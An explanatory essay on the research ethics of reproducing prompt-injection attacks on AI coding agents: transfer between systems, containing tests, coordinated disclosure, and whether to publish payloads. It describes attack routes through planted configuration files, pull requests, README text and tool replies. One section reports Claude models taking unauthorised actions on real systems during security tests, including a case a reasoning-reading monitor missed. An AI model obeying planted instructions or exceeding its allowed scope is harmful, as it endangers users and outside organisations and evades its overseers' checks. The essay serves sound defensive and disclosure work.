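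The opposing view is that developers can learn very little about their own agent from another agent's failure, because the outcome depends on the details. The same experiments support this view. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same basic design as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received the same malicious file in the same workflow, but it didn't follow the instruction. A one-line setting stopped a third of the pull-request attacks. Moving identical text from a tool's output to its description nearly erased the ranking of 13 models. Harnesses also differ in which protections they have and which are on by default, so *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) rates both separately for 40 coding agents.

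Much of the disagreement comes from using "flaw" for two things. One is the general weakness, that a model may follow instructions from the wrong source. The other is a particular attack that turns the weakness into harm. For harm to occur, several things have to happen in turn:

chance of harm = chance the agent reads the payload × chance the model then follows it × chance the surrounding software then lets the harm happen

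The shared design is a reason to expect the second factor to be above zero in most agents, but it doesn't determine the factor's size and has no bearing on the other two. In the example of the document and the file tool, suppose an agent reads the document 90% of the time and its model follows the instruction half of the time. If the path check is missing, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 45% of attempts. In a second agent with the same model and a proper path check, the attack never causes this harm. The second agent still has the weakness, though, and a different attack might exploit it.

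One confirmed reproduction proves that an agent has a flaw, but estimating how many agents share it requires a representative sample. If researchers drew ten agents at random from a complete list and an attack worked on all ten, the 95% interval for the share of vulnerable agents on the list would run from 72% to 100%. They could not calculate such an interval if they had chosen the agents for their popularity or because the attack looked likely to work. The studies of transfer between models, harnesses and platforms all used hand-picked systems. They can show that a flaw affects more than one product, but the share of their systems that failed is not an estimate for agents in general.

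Findings about ordinary coding errors apply to fewer other agents, but with more certainty. If a published flaw is a missing check in one version of a tool, every agent that uses that version has the same error, though an agent's settings may prevent anyone from reaching the faulty code. An agent whose developers wrote their own tool doesn't inherit the error, but they may have made the same mistake.

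## What may researchers test, report and publish?

A confirmed attack can affect everyone who runs the vulnerable software, including people who never agreed to a test. Researchers therefore have to keep the test away from other people's systems, decide whom to tell about the result, and choose how much of the attack to publish. Ordinary software security practices cover much of this, but they work best when a flaw has one owner and a definite fix, and the flaws behind attacks on agents often have neither.

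### Keeping the test contained

Isbarov and colleagues attacked only their own repositories, used their own API keys, paid the bills and limited the load they put on outside services. They estimated the effect of a large cost-inflating attack by multiplying the cost of single runs instead of carrying one out. By this estimate, 100 malicious pull requests would cost a project owner between $32 and $111. They dropped another attack because it needed text that breaks the model provider's content policy. They describe it as a proposal and leave it out of their counts.

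A test on a private machine needs limits too. Liang and colleagues put the attacker and the target in separate containers and set a time limit (300 seconds in their sample task). Besides using dummy credentials, researchers can block network access to limit where an attack can send data. They can also cap time and tokens so that a stuck agent doesn't run up a bill overnight.

Someone also has to check that the limits work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models, which included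 Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, ran without the safeguards of the released products, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It also believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Text in a prompt can't block a network connection, so the test environment itself has to block outside addresses, and the tester should try to reach the internet from inside it before the first run.

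Anthropic's tests used the model as the attacker, whereas most reproductions attack the agent. The danger is much the same, because after a successful injection the agent follows the attacker's instructions and has working tools. It can't be relied on to stay within a limit that exists only in its prompt.

Stating the scope is still worthwhile. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, however, stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

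The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it also called for other labs to run similar reviews. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three main incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A log of network connections doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing, so it is probably a better way to detect such incidents.

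Some tests need a live connection, as the GitHub experiments did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For such tests, researchers can allow only the addresses the test requires and watch the run as it happens.

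### Ethics rules and legal protection

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is a common reference point for ethics in computer security research. It adapts older principles for research on human subjects and sets out four: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Respect for persons is a reason not to test an email agent on a real inbox without the consent of the people whose messages are in it. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, including harms to people outside the study. Justice is relevant when researchers gain a publication while volunteer maintainers and users who rarely update bear the risk.

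Conferences have turned some of this into submission rules. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the leading conferences in the field, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their code and data or explain why they can't. The two requirements can conflict when the code is a working attack. The paper by Isbarov and colleagues has one appendix on ethics and another on sharing code and data.

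The law is simplest when researchers attack a copy of an open-source agent on their own machine, because the licence lets them run and modify it. But the backbone model and any connected platform usually belong to someone else, whose terms still apply. The OpenClaw project promises on its security programme page not to take legal action against good-faith security research, but it can't promise this on behalf of a model provider, a messaging platform or a stranger whose installation the researcher attacks.

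In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. This policy doesn't change the law itself, prevent private lawsuits, or bind state prosecutors or other countries. It covers testing and correcting security flaws. It is less clear whether it would protect someone who makes a hosted model break its provider's rules without finding a flaw in the provider's software.

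### Why a known attack may still need a report

A researcher who repeats a published attack on the version named in the advisory, and gets the published result, usually has nothing new to tell the maintainers. But if the attack also works on a version that was supposed to contain the fix, the researcher should treat this as a new flaw and report it privately. Users of that version believe they are safe, and announcing it publicly would alert attackers to the flaw. The same applies if the attack works on a product the advisory doesn't mention.

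A fix protects only the people who install it. Wang and colleagues found that 93 of the workflows they flagged had copied an outdated version of one template. A paper that makes an old attack easier to run can harm people who haven't updated, even if it reveals nothing secret.

Reruns also turn up flaws nobody was looking for. Liang and colleagues came across eight extra vulnerabilities: three cases of server-side request forgery, two of command injection, and one each of unauthorised access, insecure configuration and remote code execution. Their paper lists each flaw's project, class and approximate location. They mention a "responsible-release process" for payload text but don't say whether the maintainers heard about the eight flaws before publication. Knowing a flaw's class and location gives a capable attacker a good start, so maintainers need advance notice of a list like this even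 if it contains no exploit.

Isbarov and colleagues did not send separate notices about two of their attacks because attacks of that general kind were already public. One attack of this kind worked against a workflow for Cline and exposed the names of the owner's private repositories. Cline isn't among the four companies they say they notified. One of the public reports they cite is a February 2026 post-mortem on Cline's own blog, so the company knew about this kind of attack, but it may not have known that this particular workflow was still vulnerable. A short notice takes little effort, so sending one would have been safer.

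### Who can fix it?

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first tells the people who can fix a flaw, then publishes the details after an agreed period. For a typical library, those people are one group of maintainers, but with an agent, several parties may each be able to stop the same attack. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes the roles of deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties that agents deal with, and users. It assigns deployers measures such as sandboxing, minimal permissions, monitoring and audit logs.

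The configuration-file attacks on GitHub workflows are a practical example of this. The table lists the countermeasures that Isbarov and colleagues discuss, along with their test results.

| Who could act | Possible change | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Stop loading instruction files from changes that nobody has approved | Projects use these files to give the agent legitimate instructions |
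| Model provider | Train the model to resist such instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted neither |
| GitHub | Stop storing a credential where the agent can read it | An attacker can still mislead the agent's review |
| Project that uses the agent | Restrict tools, remove instruction files or accept only trusted contributors | Some legitimate work no longer gets an automated review |

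None of these changes is a complete fix. Accepting only trusted contributors stopped all nine pull-request attacks in the test, but it denied everyone else the service. Letting the agent give advice but not merge changes kept it from merging a bad change on its own, but did not stop any of the nine attacks from reaching its original goal.

Isbarov and colleagues sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full reproduction details and suggested countermeasures, and waited for the agreed period to end. These companies can change their own products and recommended settings, but they can't easily edit the tens of thousands of workflow files that other people have written. Most owners of those files will learn about the problem when the paper comes out, so the paper has to include the changes they should make. The first recommendation here should be the one-line setting that keeps the credential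 off the machine.

Timing is also harder with several parties. In an open-source project, the fix for a flaw is public, and a careful reader can work out the attack from it. If the harness developer publishes a fix while the model provider is still working on its own, users of other harnesses may be exposed in the meantime. A single agreed date avoids this, but the parties work at different speeds. OpenClaw aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium ones within 90. Those targets make sense for a missing check in the code, but a model's tendency to follow planted instructions may need new training, which can only reduce it.

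### Does prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

Maintainers sometimes don't regard a successful prompt injection as a security flaw. OpenClaw's security guide has a section headed "Not vulnerabilities by design", and its first item is attacks that rely only on prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. The project usually closes such reports without action. The guide had been reorganised by August 2026 but still included this section.

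However, OpenClaw promises on its security programme page that "Nothing is out of scope", and lists direct and indirect injection among the risks it intends to address. This promise is compatible with the earlier statement if the earlier statement describes which reports count as vulnerabilities and the promise describes which parts of the project the programme covers. A researcher who had read only the promise would still be surprised if the project closed their report.

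The rule covers the document example when the missing path check lets the agent open the outside file, because the attack has crossed a boundary that the software was supposed to enforce. If the document instead makes the agent email a private file to a stranger, and the agent had permission both to read the file and to send email, no boundary has failed. Under the rule, the project would probably close that report, even though the user has lost a private file in both cases.

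The rule has a reasonable basis. OpenClaw is meant for a single trusted operator, who decides what the agent may touch, and the guide warns that no setup is perfectly secure. The maintainers can't fix a backbone model that another company trains. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, nearly every agent that reads outside content would have one permanently, and no advisory could name a version that fixes it.

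But maintainers control more than the rule implies. OpenClaw's plans include asking for explicit approval before sensitive actions, which could have stopped the email. If a project can reduce a harm by changing its own code, the fact that the model caused it is a weak reason to close the report.

Whether an attack counts as a vulnerability also depends on the default settings, and OpenClaw's pages give different defaults. According to the security guide, the default for a trusted single operator is to run commands on the host machine without asking for approval. According to the programme page, the default is to refuse commands that aren't on an approved list and to ask the user. The pages may describe different versions. An injected command that ran without approval would be expected behaviour under the first default, but under the second it would have bypassed a policy and would count as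 a vulnerability. A report therefore has to give the settings in force when the attack worked.

OpenClaw does accept flaws that start with an injection if they cross a boundary. OSV (2026), a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has an advisory from May about a guard that failed to stop the model from changing some of OpenClaw's settings. Only the owner could reach the affected function, which would normally justify a lower severity. The maintainers kept it at "high" because they don't treat the model as trusted, and this guard was the boundary between the model and the operator. A CVE entry listed by the security company Rapid7, apparently for the same flaw, describes the attacker as a "prompt-injected model". The advisory is classed as missing authorisation, so searching for the prompt injection class would not find it.

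Lv and colleagues report that 12 of the vulnerabilities they found in coding agents now have CVE identifiers. In seven of the 12, according to their descriptions, the attacker's text reaches the agent through material it reads while working.

| Where the attacker's text was | Agents affected | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| README files (project descriptions) | Aider, Roo-Code | 3 |
| Coding standards supplied as project guidance | Aider, MetaGPT | 2 |
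| Comments in retrieved code | Roo-Code | 1 |
| Replies from a tool server | Roo-Code | 1 |
| Other or no injected text | Aider, MetaGPT, Roo-Code | 5 |

None of the 12 is officially classified as prompt injection. Five of the seven are listed as code injection, one as SQL injection and one as server-side request forgery. Yet Lv and colleagues say the attacks in two of the Roo-Code records violated the separation of outside content from trusted instructions, which amounts to prompt injection.

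These records don't prove OpenClaw's rule wrong. They concern other projects, and a CVE identifier doesn't mean the maintainers agreed with the finding or fixed it. Some cases are also debatable. In the request-forgery case, Aider asks the user for permission before it fetches an address, but it doesn't check whether the address is internal. Lv and colleagues count the missing check as a vulnerability. A maintainer might answer that the user approved the request, though the user probably had no idea what the address was.

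The disagreement is partly about what a vulnerability record is for. Excluding attacks that no version fixes makes sense if the record is meant to tell administrators which version to install, but it hides a large part of the risk if the record is meant to warn people about harm. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by splitting their report. They can report the missing check to the maintainers as a vulnerability. They can also tell the model provider how often the model follows the planted text, and give the maintainers the same figure as a reason to add safeguards.

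### The cost to maintainers

Someone has to spend time on every report, and on open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 OpenClaw advisories that arrived over about 75 days, which is more than six a day, not counting reports that never became advisories.

Automated tools make it very easy to produce more suspected attacks. The auditing system that Lv and colleagues built took about 40 minutes per agent on average and proposed 14 attack paths each time. If the researchers had reported every path for all five agents, the maintainers would have had to investigate 26 that the system's own tests had not confirmed. Confirming an attack before reporting it moves that work from the maintainers to the people making the claim, who should be the ones to do it.

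OpenClaw now gives low priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, a demonstrated impact or a proposed fix. It says the policy is a response to the volume of AI-generated scanner findings, and argues that asking for a fix filters out people who don't understand what they are reporting. The first two requirements are easy to defend. Asking for a fix could delay a serious report from someone who can demonstrate the harm but doesn't know the code well enough to repair it, and attacks that depend on the model may have no simple fix.

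Projects can prevent some bad reports by publishing what they don't consider a security issue. The blog post *not a security issue* (May 2026) describes a collection of about 500 repositories that include a threat-model file, a document setting out which attacks a project tries to withstand. The files have many names and are sometimes several folders deep, so an automated tool has to search for them. A standard format for listing what is in and out of scope has existed for a couple of years, but the post's author hadn't seen a scanner that reads it. Many widely used projects don't have a security policy. The post recommends at least a contact address and a private reporting channel, because otherwise a researcher may only be able to file a report on a public issue page, where attackers can read it too.

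### Publishing payloads and code

Three of the studies made different choices about what to release.

| Study | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Isbarov and colleagues | Testing framework and payloads for all eleven attacks | The payloads, until the disclosure period had ended |
| Liang and colleagues | Code, benchmark and evaluation material | Reusable payload text, from the paper |
| Lv and colleagues | Code, reproduction instructions and proof-of-concept results, in an anonymised repository | Detailed discussion of undisclosed flaws, from the paper |

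The differences are smaller than they look. Liang and colleagues released a benchmark made up of working copies of vulnerable software, and their paper's appendix includes a complete sample task for a flaw that already has a CVE record. Lv and colleagues don't say whether the results in their repository include the undisclosed flaws. If the results do, leaving those flaws out of the paper achieves little, because the paper gives the repository's address. Their tool is also a concern because it writes payloads designed to get past an agent's defences and could help an attacker find flaws that no advisory mentions.

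Isbarov and colleagues make the most explicit argument for publishing. They argue that keeping quiet would leave attackers with the advantage, because the weakness isn't obscure, the vulnerable workflow files are public and easy to find, and maintainers who know about the countermeasures can apply them with little effort. Publication also lets other people check the result and lets developers who have changed the harness test whether the old attack still works.

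The public workflow files are also the best argument against publishing payloads. An attacker can search for the files as easily as a researcher can, and a ready-made payload removes most of the remaining work. A flaw can also remain after the disclosure period ends. Isbarov and colleagues don't report whether the providers have fixed the flaws, and many project owners won't have changed their settings by the time the payloads are published.

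Withholding the exact wording of the configuration-file attacks probably gives very little protection. The paraphrases that Isbarov and colleagues tried worked as well as the originals, so anyone who understands the method could write their own version. Withholding the gradient-based text that Hofer and colleagues tested would be a real obstacle to copying, because a reader couldn't recreate it from a description. However, that text transferred poorly to leading closed models, which makes it less dangerous to release.

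None of these studies measured whether publishing payloads leads to more attacks. Nakibly and Babo found very few hidden attacks on GitHub. Researchers could use that count as a baseline and repeat the search after a major release of payloads to see whether the number had risen, although the search would miss attacks that aren't hidden and attacks in private repositories.

Researchers can publish the pinned environment, the verifier and a harmless payload that only writes a marker file, and give the damaging version only to people who ask and can explain why they need it. Most readers can then confirm that the flaw exists, but they can't check the published success rate, because a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a damaging one. Requests also take time to answer, and the person handling them may no longer be available after a few years. Full release is easier to justify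 once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and most users have patched it. If the only remedy is a setting that thousands of project owners have to change themselves, there is a stronger case for giving them some warning before full release.
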